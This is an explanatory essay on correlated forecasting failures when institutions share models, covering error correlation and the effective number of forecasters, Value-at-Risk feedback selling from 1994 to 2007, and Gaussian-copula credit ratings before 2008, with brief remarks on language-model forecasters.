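# Correlated failures when many institutions rely on the same forecasting models

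## How shared models make forecasts fail together

Banks forecast trading losses, insurers forecast damage from next season's storms, and governments forecast the path of the economy or an epidemic. Few of them build their forecasting tools from scratch. They buy the same software, fit equations to the same public statistics and hire people who learned the same methods, so a fault in any one of these can make many of their forecasts wrong on the same day and in the same direction. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "monoculture" for the extreme case, in which many decision-makers all use one algorithm.

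The newest type of model that institutions share for forecasting is the large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. A language-model forecaster is such a program when someone asks it for the probability of a future event, usually after giving it search tools and instructions. To what extent will institutions that forecast with the same few models, old or new, be wrong at the same time? Do the lessons that banks, weather services and epidemiologists learned about shared errors also apply to language models?

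### Errors, failures and actions

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome. If a bank forecasts growth of 3% and growth comes in at 1%, the error is +2 percentage points. For a yes/no event, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 70% forecast has an error of −0.3 in the first case and +0.7 in the second.

Error correlation measures how closely two forecasters' errors move together over many forecasts. It usually falls between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical in pattern), and is rarely negative. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) write in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that the errors of economic forecasts are "invariably positively correlated" because forecasters' information overlaps.

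Error correlation measures only how each forecaster's errors vary around their own average, so it doesn't detect a constant bias that two forecasters share, such as overstating growth by one point every year. It can also be high when neither forecaster has done anything wrong. If two forecasters correctly put 50% on heads for each of a hundred coin tosses, their errors match perfectly because each result differs from both forecasts by the same amount. A high error correlation means that averaging the two forecasts will help little, but it does not by itself prove that the forecasters share a defect.

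In a correlated failure, many institutions are badly wrong at the same time because their forecasts share a source of error. This differs from correlated action, in which many institutions do the same thing at once because their models or limits prescribe it, whether or not the forecast is wrong. For example, an accurate hurricane warning can still jam the only road out of town because everyone leaves at once. In finance, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) describes automated risk controls that respond to the same measured volatility through the same risk models. When volatility rises, they all cut holdings, and the selling does damage even if they all measured volatility correctly. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules of thumb briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value.

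None of this requires a plan. Traders who hit the same loss limit on the same afternoon will sell together without communicating. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) holds that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional and that AI agents differ in this respect, but the claim about humans seems wrong.

### Where shared errors come from

The plainest source is the same model. Two insurers that license one storm model make one error between them, however different their offices look.

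Sharing data has a similar but weaker effect. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts, not their errors, was 0.60. Broomell and Budescu then model each expert's opinion as a weighted sum of cues plus random noise. Experts agree more when they weight the cues alike and when their opinions contain less noise, but the correlation among the cues is central. Two economists who watch different indicators, such as factory orders and rail freight, will still agree to the extent that those indicators move together, so separate data sets are less of a safeguard than they appear.

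A shared method can also make forecasts fail together. Broomell and Budescu quote Winkler, who observed in 1981 that experts often share training and use similar statistical procedures. A shared assumption is harder to spot because the data and the code may both differ. One team might estimate flood losses from river gauges and another from insurance claims, but both might assume that the next thirty years of rain will resemble the last thirty.

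The last source of correlated failure is imitation. In the standard laboratory test of herding, each participant receives a private clue about the right answer and also sees what earlier participants chose. A cascade begins when people disregard their own clues and follow the others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) that reran this test with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their own clues 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans, and cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions, compared with roughly 20% of the humans'. On that evidence, copying may be a smaller worry for language models than for people. But the 2026 paper also constructs a case in which agents with no information in common still move together because each defers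 more to the others under stress.

These sources overlap in practice, and nobody has cleanly separated them for language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests three possible reasons why models from competing companies make similar errors: overlapping training text, similar tuning on human feedback, and similar architecture. The paper's data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

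### What an average of dependent forecasts is worth

The usual defence against a bad forecast is to average several forecasts. How much this helps depends on how correlated their errors are.

Take n forecasts whose errors average zero. Let each have the same error variance σ² (its mean squared error), and let every pair have the same error correlation ρ. The error of the averaged forecast is the sum of the n errors divided by n, so its variance is the variance of that sum divided by n². The n errors contribute σ² each, or nσ² in all. Each error also pairs with n−1 others, and every such pairing adds a covariance of ρσ², which makes n(n−1)ρσ². Adding the two amounts and dividing by n² gives

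variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n

When n forecasts have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the benefit of averaging them depends on ρ. At ρ = 0, the error variance of the average is σ²/n, so averaging ten forecasts cuts it to a tenth. At ρ = 1, it stays at σ² however many forecasts are averaged. For values in between, it falls towards ρσ² as n grows but never below it. In Diebold and colleagues' setup, each error is the sum of a common component, which affects every forecaster, and a private component, and ρ is the common component's share of the variance. The private components cancel out as more forecasts are averaged, but the common component remains.

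Now ask how many independent forecasts, m, would do equally well. Their average would have variance σ²/m, and setting the two variances equal gives

effective number of models = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

As the number of models n grows, the equivalent number of independent models approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. Ten models are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones at ρ = 0.2 and only 1.3 at ρ = 0.77.

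| Error correlation ρ | 3 models | 10 models | 50 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 4.63 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out how many independent experts a group of correlated experts is equivalent to when their errors are jointly normal, and called the resulting upper bounds "remarkably low". People seem to find this result hard to believe, and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) wrote *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* to explain the intuition behind it. They concluded that an additional correlated expert usually adds very little.

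Under the assumptions above, changing the weights cannot get past the ceiling, because Diebold and colleagues show that equal weights are already the best ones. Real forecasters differ in accuracy and in how closely they resemble one another. The variance formula still gives the expected result for a group drawn at random if σ² is the average variance and ρ is the average covariance divided by that average variance. A well-chosen group can do better than a random one, which is a reason to seek out independent models.

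In practice, the correlations are high. For the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, Diebold and colleagues estimate ρ at 0.80–0.84 for growth and 0.58–0.65 for inflation, depending on the horizon. The survey averaged 38 participants, who by the formula are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters for growth one quarter ahead and 1.7 for inflation.

The figure of 0.77 comes from Spiro, who asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes/no questions that had already resolved. All three models also leaned towards "yes" on average, and averaging their forecasts does not remove a bias they share. The models are now old, and part of the 0.77 must come from the coin-toss effect, surprise that no forecaster could have avoided. The figure is still a guide to how much a user gains by asking all three, at least for questions like these,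 where the three together were worth about 1.2 independent models.

Asking one model many times adds even less independent information than asking different models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave order-of-magnitude estimation problems to 15 small and mid-sized open models. Thirty answers from a single model were worth 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers with the correlation they measured between different models would be worth 1.65. The problems were not forecasts, so the exact values may not apply to forecasting.

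Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy when the models share their errors. Similarly, *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that agreement among human experts on a panel did not predict how well the panel performed.

### Twenty institutions, one model or twenty

So far the concern has been one institution that averages many forecasts. It is more troubling when many institutions each use a single forecast, because the system's risk can then change greatly while the average institution's risk stays the same.

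If twenty institutions each use a model that fails badly one year in twenty, the expected number of failures is one a year, whether the models are shared or independent. An inspector who examined the institutions one at a time would find no difference. But if they all share one model, all twenty fail together in one year out of twenty, and none fail in the other nineteen. With independent models, most years have two failures or fewer, and ten or more institutions fail together about once in 90 million years.

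Institutions that share a model also look safer most of the time. There is a 60% chance that none of them fails in ten years, whereas with independent models at least one institution fails in nearly two years out of three.

Whether the clustering matters depends on how cost rises with the number of simultaneous failures. If twenty failures at once cost twenty times as much as one, clustering makes no difference. Kobayashi (2013), in *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems*, follows earlier work in letting the cost of n simultaneous bank failures grow as n to the power s, with s above 1 where joint failures do disproportionate harm. One reason he gives for such harm is that liquidity hoarding would grow as more banks fail, leaving firms and households short of money. With s = 2, the expected yearly cost is about 2 units for independent models and 20 for the shared one.

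The figure of 90 million years is not reassuring, because it holds only if the models fail completely independently. Suppose that each model still fails one year in twenty, but that once in 200 years a common cause makes all twenty fail together.

| | One shared model | Independent models | Independent except for a rare common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Years with no failure | 95% | 36% | 39% |
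| Ten or more fail together | once in 20 years | once in about 90 million years | once in about 200 years |
| Expected cost a year, s = 2 | 20 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

In the last column, the correlation between any two institutions' failures is only about 0.1, and by the effective-number formula the twenty models are equivalent to seven independent ones. That describes ordinary years fairly well, but not a year when many institutions fail together. Dependence that shows up mainly in extreme outcomes is called tail dependence, and it requires measures other than a plain correlation. The example also leaves out contagion. Banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause another's even if their models have nothing in common.

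Sharing a model could still be better overall, because the example assumes that all models fail equally often, and a shared model may well be more reliable. At s = 2, it would have to fail only about once in 205 years, rather than once in twenty, to do no more harm than twenty independent ones. That is a demanding standard, though a lower s would relax it. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, the 2011 paper by Beale and colleagues on which Kobayashi builds, examines the same conflict in investments. A bank that diversifies lowers its own risk of failure, but many banks that diversify in similar ways become likely to fail together. Kobayashi finds that the better choice depends on how common extreme losses are. When returns follow a normal distribution, identical diversified portfolios are better for any system of more than four unconnected banks. When extreme losses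 are much more frequent, different portfolios remain better until the system has about thirty banks.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against judging algorithmic monoculture by analogy with farming, where a single pest can destroy a single crop. They focus mainly on hiring and conclude that most objections to monoculture there fail. They grant that using a single algorithm wastes the information in a diverse set, but reply that the set could be combined into one algorithm that performs at least as well, if that is feasible. This reply is strong for hiring but weaker for banks or insurers, because twenty institutions that all adopt the same combined algorithm will fail less often but will still fail in the same year.

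## Value-at-Risk and simultaneous selling, 1994 to 2007

Value-at-Risk, or VaR, is a forecast of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, at a set level of probability. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $2 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Large banks began to use the measure in the early 1990s, and it spread quickly. Jorion (2007), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, reports that 5% of the banks and securities houses in an international survey disclosed VaR figures in 1993, and 98% did in 2001.

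Firms also use VaR as a limit, telling traders to keep it below a certain figure, and regulators use it to set banks' capital requirements. VaR can therefore lead both to shared errors, if many firms underestimate their losses together, and to correlated action, if a rise in VaR makes them all sell.

### How a bank computes VaR

The simplest method uses only the size of the portfolio and its volatility, the standard deviation of its daily returns. If returns follow a normal distribution around zero, they fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below zero on 1% of days. A $100 million portfolio with a daily volatility of 1% therefore has a one-day 99% VaR of $100 million × 0.01 × 2.33, or $2.33 million.

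The harder part is to estimate volatility, and firms do this from recent prices. RiskMetrics, a standard model of this kind, updates the variance (the square of volatility) each day:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest return)²

Under this rule, the average age of the data, weighted by influence, is about 17 trading days. A slower method gives equal weight to each of the last 250 days. Many banks prefer historical simulation, in which they apply each past day's price changes to today's holdings and find the loss that only 1% of those days would have exceeded. This method doesn't assume a normal distribution, which understates large losses. But each new day is only one of 250, so VaR hardly moves until several bad days have accumulated.

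The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulators, made these calculations more alike. From January 1998, its 1996 amendment allowed banks to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. These models usually gave lower requirements than the standard formula, so most large banks adopted them. The rules prescribed a 99% probability, a ten-day horizon and at least a year of price history. They also required banks to use the same VaR forecast in their own management, so, as Jorion points out, the regulators' parameters affected daily decisions.

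The capital requirement is the latest VaR or at least three times the average VaR of the last 60 trading days, whichever is higher, plus a charge for risks specific to individual securities. Banks may calculate the ten-day VaR by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten. For the $100 million portfolio, that gives a ten-day VaR of $7.4 million and a requirement of about $22 million before the extra charge. Regulators also count exceptions, or days when a bank lost more than its VaR. If there are more than four in a year, they can raise the multiplier from three, and it reaches four at ten exceptions. A bank may therefore need a third more capital just after its model has failed, which is probably a bad time to raise it.

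### From one firm's limit to a market-wide sale

Suppose the firm with the $100 million portfolio has a VaR limit of $2.33 million. If volatility doubles to 2%, VaR doubles too, and the firm must sell half the portfolio to get back to the limit.

Estimated volatility seldom doubles overnight, but a single bad day can still force a sale. If prices fall by 5%, the firm's portfolio shrinks to $95 million. The RiskMetrics formula raises estimated volatility from 1% to 1.56%, and at that level the limit allows a portfolio of only $64 million, so the firm sells $31 million the next day. If every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 3%, as might happen in a nervous market, this sale lowers it by 0.9%, which is too little to force another sale.

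If ten firms hold the same portfolio under the same limit, together they sell $310 million, and the price falls by 9.3%. Estimated volatility rises to 2.7%, so they sell another $215 million, and the price falls by a further 6.5%. A small third round follows before the selling stops. Each firm then holds about $32 million. In total, the selling has lowered the price by 15.6%, about three times as much as the original bad news did and about seventeen times as much as one firm's selling would.

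| Volatility model | Price effect of $100 million of sales | Further fall, one firm | Further fall, ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskMetrics, weight 0.94 on old variance | 1% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| RiskMetrics, weight 0.94 on old variance | 3% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| Same formula, weight 0.992 | 3% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Equal weights over 250 days | 3% | none | none |

The example is artificial, but it suggests that the danger arises only when the market is thin, the model reacts quickly, and the firms hold similar positions. If five of the ten had bet on a fall in prices, they would also have to shrink their positions, but they would do so by buying. The two groups could then trade with each other, and the price would barely move.

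The firms' simultaneous selling also makes their forecasts wrong. After the first bad day, each firm's model implied only a 1% chance that the next day's fall would exceed 3.6%, but the fall was 9.3%. Although every firm had applied the formula correctly, all ten forecasts failed together because no model allowed for the other nine firms' selling.

### The warnings and the crisis of 1998

The best-known statement of this argument is *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (Persaud, 2000), by Avinash Persaud, then head of global trading and research at State Street Bank. The paper argued that investors often herd and that risk management tied to market prices interacts badly with herding. When volatility rises, some banks hit their VaR limits and sell the same asset, which raises volatility further and causes more banks to hit their limits.

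Seven academics, most of them at the London School of Economics, made a broader case in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001), written when the Basel Committee proposed to extend the use of banks' internal models. They argued that risk models, unlike weather forecasts, can affect what they predict, because traders who act on a volatility forecast change volatility. In calm markets this matters little, because traders differ in their holdings and appetite for risk, and their trades roughly offset one another. In a crisis, firms with similar models respond alike, so their trades no longer offset one another.

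They also thought that VaR rules remove the buyers who would normally end a fall in prices. When cautious banks have to sell, a less cautious investor, such as a hedge fund, can usually buy cheaply. If that investor faces a VaR limit too, it cannot. In the simulations that Daníelsson and colleagues cite, prices were lower and shocks lasted longer under VaR regulation, and markets could collapse in conditions where unregulated ones would not. The simulations show that this could happen but not how often it does, since the result depends on how strictly the rules limit potential buyers.

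Both warnings drew on the events of 1998. Russia defaulted on its debt in August, and the turmoil that followed nearly bankrupted the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. In 1999 *The Economist* argued that higher VaR had forced banks to find more capital or cut their positions, and that they had cut their positions in the autumn of 1998.

One of the sharpest moves of the crisis came in October, when the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, a loss of about 15%. Banks, hedge funds and ordinary companies had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets, expecting the dollar to keep rising. When it weakened, they all tried to leave the trade at once. Although their selling was correlated, it is a poor example of the harm done by VaR, because Daníelsson and colleagues themselves attribute the speed of the fall to stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a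 set level), cancelled options and the unwinding of related hedges.

Their other example, the stock market crash of October 1987, has a similar weakness. Many institutions then used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures as prices fell to cap losses. They all tried to sell at once, and the futures market stopped working properly. But Jorion's *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002) cites a study by Roll which found that the average fall was smaller in the five national markets where investors used portfolio insurance than in the eighteen where they did not. That comparison makes it hard to treat the strategy as the main cause of a worldwide crash, though it may still have deepened the fall in the United States.

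### How similar were the banks?

Banks keep their trading positions secret, so researchers have compared their profits and VaR figures instead. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, used confidential daily data from six large US banks for January 1998 to March 2000. The correlations between the banks' daily trading results were positive but mostly below 0.2, and they stayed low even from August to October 1998. The correlations between five-day results were roughly twice as high, perhaps because a shock does not reach every market on the same day. The correlations between the banks' VaR figures were negative as often as positive.

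Jorion later examined quarterly reports from eleven US banks that held more than 90% of the capital US banks set aside against trading risk. From 1995 to 2003, these banks' trading revenues, as a share of their trading assets, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.163. Under the formula for the effective number of models, eleven banks with that correlation are equivalent to about four independent ones. This is much more variety than among the professional economists who forecast US growth.

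However, the average gives small and large banks the same weight. JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America held 69% of the group's trading assets, and the correlation between their revenues was 0.709. Jorion accepts that this might be a concern but replies that trading was only a small part of US commercial banks' risks.

His other main finding was that the average correlation between changes in two banks' capital charges was −0.033 between 1998 and 2003. Only one of the 55 pairs had a correlation clearly different from zero. From June to September 1998, when the vicious circle should have been at its worst, the combined charge rose by just 4.5%.

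This evidence is weaker than it looks. VaR depends on both volatility and the size of the position, so a bank that sells half its holdings when volatility doubles will report the same VaR as before. A flat VaR could mean that nothing happened or that banks sold heavily to stay within their limits. Jorion mentions that banks may have cut positions but does not test whether they did. The evidence from trading revenue is better, since similar positions should produce similar losses whether or not the banks then sell.

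Even so, average correlations may miss the days with the most extreme losses. Jorion acknowledges that his samples were too short to examine extreme outcomes, and that quarterly figures can hide the risks of portfolios that change quickly. In the third quarter of 1998, the eleven banks' combined trading revenue was slightly negative for the only time in 35 quarters, mainly because the larger banks lost money. Almost all the exceptions that Berkowitz and O'Brien recorded fell between August and October of that year. Tail dependence would produce this pattern of low correlation in ordinary times and bad results in the same few months, but six banks in one crisis are too few to measure it.

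A stronger argument against the vicious circle is that the Basel charge moved too slowly to cause a panic. The requirement for a year of price history rules out the RiskMetrics weight of 0.94 on old variance; the lowest weight the rules allow is about 0.992. Averaging VaR over 60 days slows the charge further. Jorion computed the 1998 charge for a fixed holding of US shares and found that it barely rose under two of the three permitted methods. It rose more under historical simulation but did not peak until the end of November, after the crisis had passed. Under the fastest permitted model, prices would have to move by about 33 standard deviations in a single day for the latest VaR to exceed three times the 60-day average.

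US commercial banks also held much more capital than the rules required, and the charge did not apply to hedge funds or investment banks. The Basel capital rule therefore very probably did not cause the selling of 1998. But firms outside the rule could use models to set limits as fast as they liked, and the evidence on bank capital does not show whether those limits forced sales. The trades alone would not show this either, because margin calls, in which lenders demand more cash after prices fall, make investors sell in the same way.

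### The price of a slow model

A model that responds slowly to changes in volatility reduces the risk of a forced sale, but it leaves VaR too low when markets become volatile. Jorion compared several methods on US share prices from 1980 to 2001. Historical simulation produced about the right number of exceptions overall, but in clusters. When he adjusted it for recent volatility with the 0.94 weight, the clusters largely disappeared, but the capital charge changed about twice as much from day to day. He concluded that stable capital should take priority over accurate daily forecasts. This is reasonable if forced selling is the greater danger, but banks will then underestimate their losses at the same time.

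VaR errors became large during the financial crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied daily results at five large US banks, three of which used standard historical simulation. They date the crisis from June 2007, when the market for mortgage-backed securities began to collapse. From then on, three of the five banks lost more than their 99% VaR on between 2.7% and 4% of trading days, and the other two did so on 5% and 10%. In a year of 250 trading days, the 10% rate would mean 25 such losses, compared with an average of 2.5 under a correct model.

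Before the crisis, the same banks had almost no exceptions, and their VaR was about twice what their results justified. Over the whole period, the exception rates of four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. The long-run average alone would have made the models look sound, because years of overstated VaR offset the crisis, when the models failed at all five banks.

The most likely shared source of error is the price history that the banks used. It covered between one and five years, and banks updated it with an average lag of about a month. When the crisis began, most of that history came from calm years. Danielsson (2002), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, had already warned that statistics from stable periods give little guidance in a crisis, because the data depend on how people behave, and their behaviour changes when a crisis comes. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* adds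 that active trading by financial institutions can reduce volatility in good times while making extreme outcomes larger. If so, the trading that makes a crisis worse also partly explains why measured risk was low beforehand.

The banks' VaR figures became highly correlated during the crisis, as the theory of the vicious circle predicts. But O'Brien and Szerszen found that the correlation came from a slow upward drift over months, as bad days entered each bank's historical data. They doubt that a drift this slow could have caused the violent feedback the theory describes. This evidence points more to shared error than to correlated action under VaR limits, although it covers only five banks and leaves out the hedge funds and other firms that traded with them.

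O'Brien and Szerszen fitted GARCH, a standard statistical model that responds quickly to recent volatility, to each bank's past trading results. During the crisis, GARCH produced fewer exceptions than the banks' own models, and they did not cluster, but there were still too many. It also overreacted to single large losses. Trading limits based on GARCH would have forced some of the sales that a slower model avoids.

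Basel rules that took effect in 2013 made the test of VaR stricter. Banks had been counting fees and commissions in the trading results that they compared with VaR, although VaR covers only changes in the value of their positions. This income could hide an exception, which is a loss larger than VaR. A bank that lost $2.5 million on its positions and earned $300,000 in fees would have recorded a loss of $2.2 million, within a VaR of $2.33 million. The new rules exclude such income, which lets regulators spot a weak model sooner but does not make banks' models less similar.

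Another proposed remedy is to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed VaR. Two portfolios can have the same VaR of $1 million even if one could lose at most $1.1 million and the other $100 million. Expected shortfall would distinguish them, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on the rarest observations. O'Brien and Szerszen's GARCH-based estimates for the crisis were well below the banks' actual average losses on days when losses exceeded VaR. Banks that estimated expected shortfall from the same calm years would also have been wrong at the same time.

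## Credit ratings and the Gaussian copula, 2000 to 2008

Banks calculate their own VaR, but many investors rely on three companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, to forecast the risk that a borrower won't repay. Their credit ratings are letter grades that stand for a probability of default (failure to repay) or an expected loss. AAA is the safest grade, BBB− is the lowest "investment grade", and anything below that is "junk". *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) lists the ten-year default rates that Fitch used in its models, from 0.19% for AAA bonds to 7.26% for BBB−.

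In the years before 2008, the agencies applied this scale to a new class of securities built from pools of mortgages and other loans. About 60% of these securities received AAA ratings, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate bonds. Many of the AAA ratings then failed within months of one another.

### How risky loans become AAA securities

Coval and colleagues explain the method with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing; otherwise it pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche bears the first $1 of losses, so it defaults if either bond does. The senior tranche defaults only if both bonds do.

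If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time and the junior one 19%. If the bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, so pooling has made it no safer than a single bond. The safety of the senior tranche therefore depends on how likely the bonds are to default together.

A bank can repeat the process. If it pools two junior tranches from separate pairs of bonds, the new senior tranche fails 3.6% of the time, provided all four bonds are independent. Pools of bonds, loans or tranches of this kind are called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US Congress, reported that CDO managers bought the lower-rated tranches of mortgage-backed securities, pooled them hoping to diversify the risk, and sold new tranches, the highest of them rated AAA. According to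 Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite, the share of CDOs built from other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

### Li's copula and the one-factor formula

The rating agencies had long experience judging companies one at a time, but that work did not require them to estimate how often companies would default together. Little data existed on joint defaults, so the agencies used a mathematical model.

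*The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the history of the Gaussian copula. The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek devised the first version between 1987 and 1991, and J.P. Morgan used the same framework in its CreditMetrics software in 1997. Both modeled only whether a borrower would default within a single period. David X. Li, who had trained as an actuary, wanted to model when each borrower would default. He borrowed a tool that other actuaries had used to price annuities for married couples, where the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying.

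A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. In *On Default Correlation* (1999, revised 2000), Li uses market prices to estimate a distribution of the time until default for each borrower. He converts each default time to a score on the normal curve, so that a time in the earliest 5% of the borrower's distribution gets a score below −1.645. He then assumes that all the borrowers' scores follow a joint normal distribution with chosen correlations, which makes the copula Gaussian. Li wrote that the problem of finding a joint distribution from the separate ones "has no unique solution". He offered the copula as a convenient choice and listed several alternatives.

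The choice of correlation can greatly change a contract's value. One of Li's examples is a contract that pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years. It is worth about 58 cents if the companies are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated, although each company's own risk is the same in both cases.

In the simplest version, every borrower has the same default probability p, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. This ρ measures how closely the borrowers' fortunes move together, not forecasters' errors. Each borrower's score is

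score = √ρ × M + √(1−ρ) × Z

where M is the state of the economy, which affects everyone, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution. A borrower defaults if the score falls below N⁻¹(p), the point on the normal curve with probability p to its left. In a very large pool, good and bad luck cancel out, so the share of borrowers who default depends only on M. The economy does worse than M = −2.326 only 1% of the time, and at that point

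default rate = N[(N⁻¹(p) + 2.326√ρ) / √(1−ρ)]

where N gives the probability to the left of a point. For p = 5%, N⁻¹(p) is −1.645. With ρ = 0.2, the expression in square brackets is (−1.645 + 1.040)/0.894, or −0.676, which gives a default rate of 25%.

Now suppose that a senior tranche bears only the losses above 20% of the pool, and that lenders recover nothing from borrowers who default.

| Correlation ρ | Default rate at the worst-1% threshold | Senior tranche's loss at that point | Chance that the senior tranche loses anything |
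|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12% | none | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 6% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 6.9% |

The average default rate is 5% in every row, so the pool as a whole is equally risky in each. A higher correlation moves risk from the junior tranches to the senior one. If the 5% refers to a ten-year period, the senior tranche would qualify for AAA on Fitch's scale at ρ = 0.05, A− at 0.2 and only BBB− at 0.5.

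### Missing tail dependence

The Gaussian copula also has no tail dependence, a flaw that remains for any ρ below 1. As outcomes become more extreme, borrowers in the model become closer to independent.

Under the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5, if one borrower has an outcome among its worst 5%, there is a 24% chance that a second borrower does too. For the worst 0.1%, the chance is only 5%. One of the alternatives in Li's paper is a mixture in which the two borrowers have the same outcome with some probability and are otherwise independent. The mixture below matches the Gaussian copula at the 5% level.

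| Outcome of one borrower | Chance that the other does as badly, Gaussian copula | Same chance, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 24% | 24% |
| Worst 1% | 13% | 21% |
| Worst 0.1% | 5% | 20% |

These models are almost indistinguishable on data from ordinary bad years, but their predictions differ fourfold for the extreme outcomes that matter most to a AAA investor. The senior tranche cannot meet the 0.19% standard for AAA if there is even a 0.5% chance in ten years of a national collapse that ruins most of the pool.

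Traders had noticed a flaw in the model. To match market prices, they had to enter a higher correlation for the most senior tranche than for the middle ones, although a single pool should have only one correlation. This adjustment partly made up for the flaw. The rating agencies had no such correction because they generally estimated default probabilities from past defaults and ignored market prices.

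### Why the second round of pooling was fragile

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs to test how much small errors matter. Each CDO held 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years, and investors recovered half their money on any bond that defaulted. The middle tranche of each CDO bore losses between 6% and 12% of the pool and earned a BBB− rating. The researchers then pooled the 40 middle tranches into a second CDO and divided it in the same way, and its middle tranche earned a AAA rating.

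When they raised the bonds' default probability from 5% to 7.5%, the new AAA tranche fell to the BBB range. At 10%, it lost half its expected value and fell off the rating scale. By contrast, the senior tranches of the original CDOs lost only 0.01% of their expected value at 10%, although their rating still dropped to the A range. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.20 to 0.60 cut the expected value of the second CDO's middle tranche by a quarter. (These correlations seem to be on a different scale from ρ above, since the default rates in the simulation fit a ρ of roughly 0.04.)

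The simulation may even understate the danger, because it treats the 40 pools as independent. In a large pool, the default rate depends only on M, so a middle tranche fails whenever M falls below a certain level. If national house prices drive M in every mortgage pool, similar tranches from different pools will fail at about the same level of M. The correlation between these tranches will therefore be close to 1, even if the correlation between individual homeowners is low. Regional differences would reduce the correlation between tranches, but probably not by much in a national slump.

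When S&P introduced its CDO Evaluator software in 2001, it set the correlation between securities backed by the same kind of loan at only 0.3, the figure it used for companies in the same industry. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces this partly to how the rating agencies divided the work. One group rated mortgage-backed securities and another rated CDOs, and the CDO group made only modest changes to its methods for corporate debt.

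The estimates of default probability were also too low. Subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) had been pooled into securities only since the 1990s, and in that time house prices had risen almost continuously and there had been one mild recession. In March 2007, an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen to its ratings if house prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period. Fitch replied that its models would "break down completely" and that a 2% annual fall might damage tranches rated as high as AA or AAA.

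### How the error spread

Investors who doubted a rating could in principle have done their own analysis, but the rules gave them little reason to. Banks had to hold only half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade securities, so a AAA tranche with a slightly higher yield was very attractive to them. Many investment managers could buy little or nothing below investment grade. Arrangers could download an agency's software to check that a planned CDO would receive the ratings it needed. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed CDOs of mortgage securities what correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had none of its own.

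A second agency's rating gave investors little extra protection. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDO ratings before the crisis, found that Moody's and S&P disagreed considerably about default correlations and even the quality of the underlying assets, yet the AAA tranches they approved were typically identical in size. Tranches rated AAA by both agencies also defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. The agencies' different assumptions should have provided some independent information, but most of it was missing from the final ratings.

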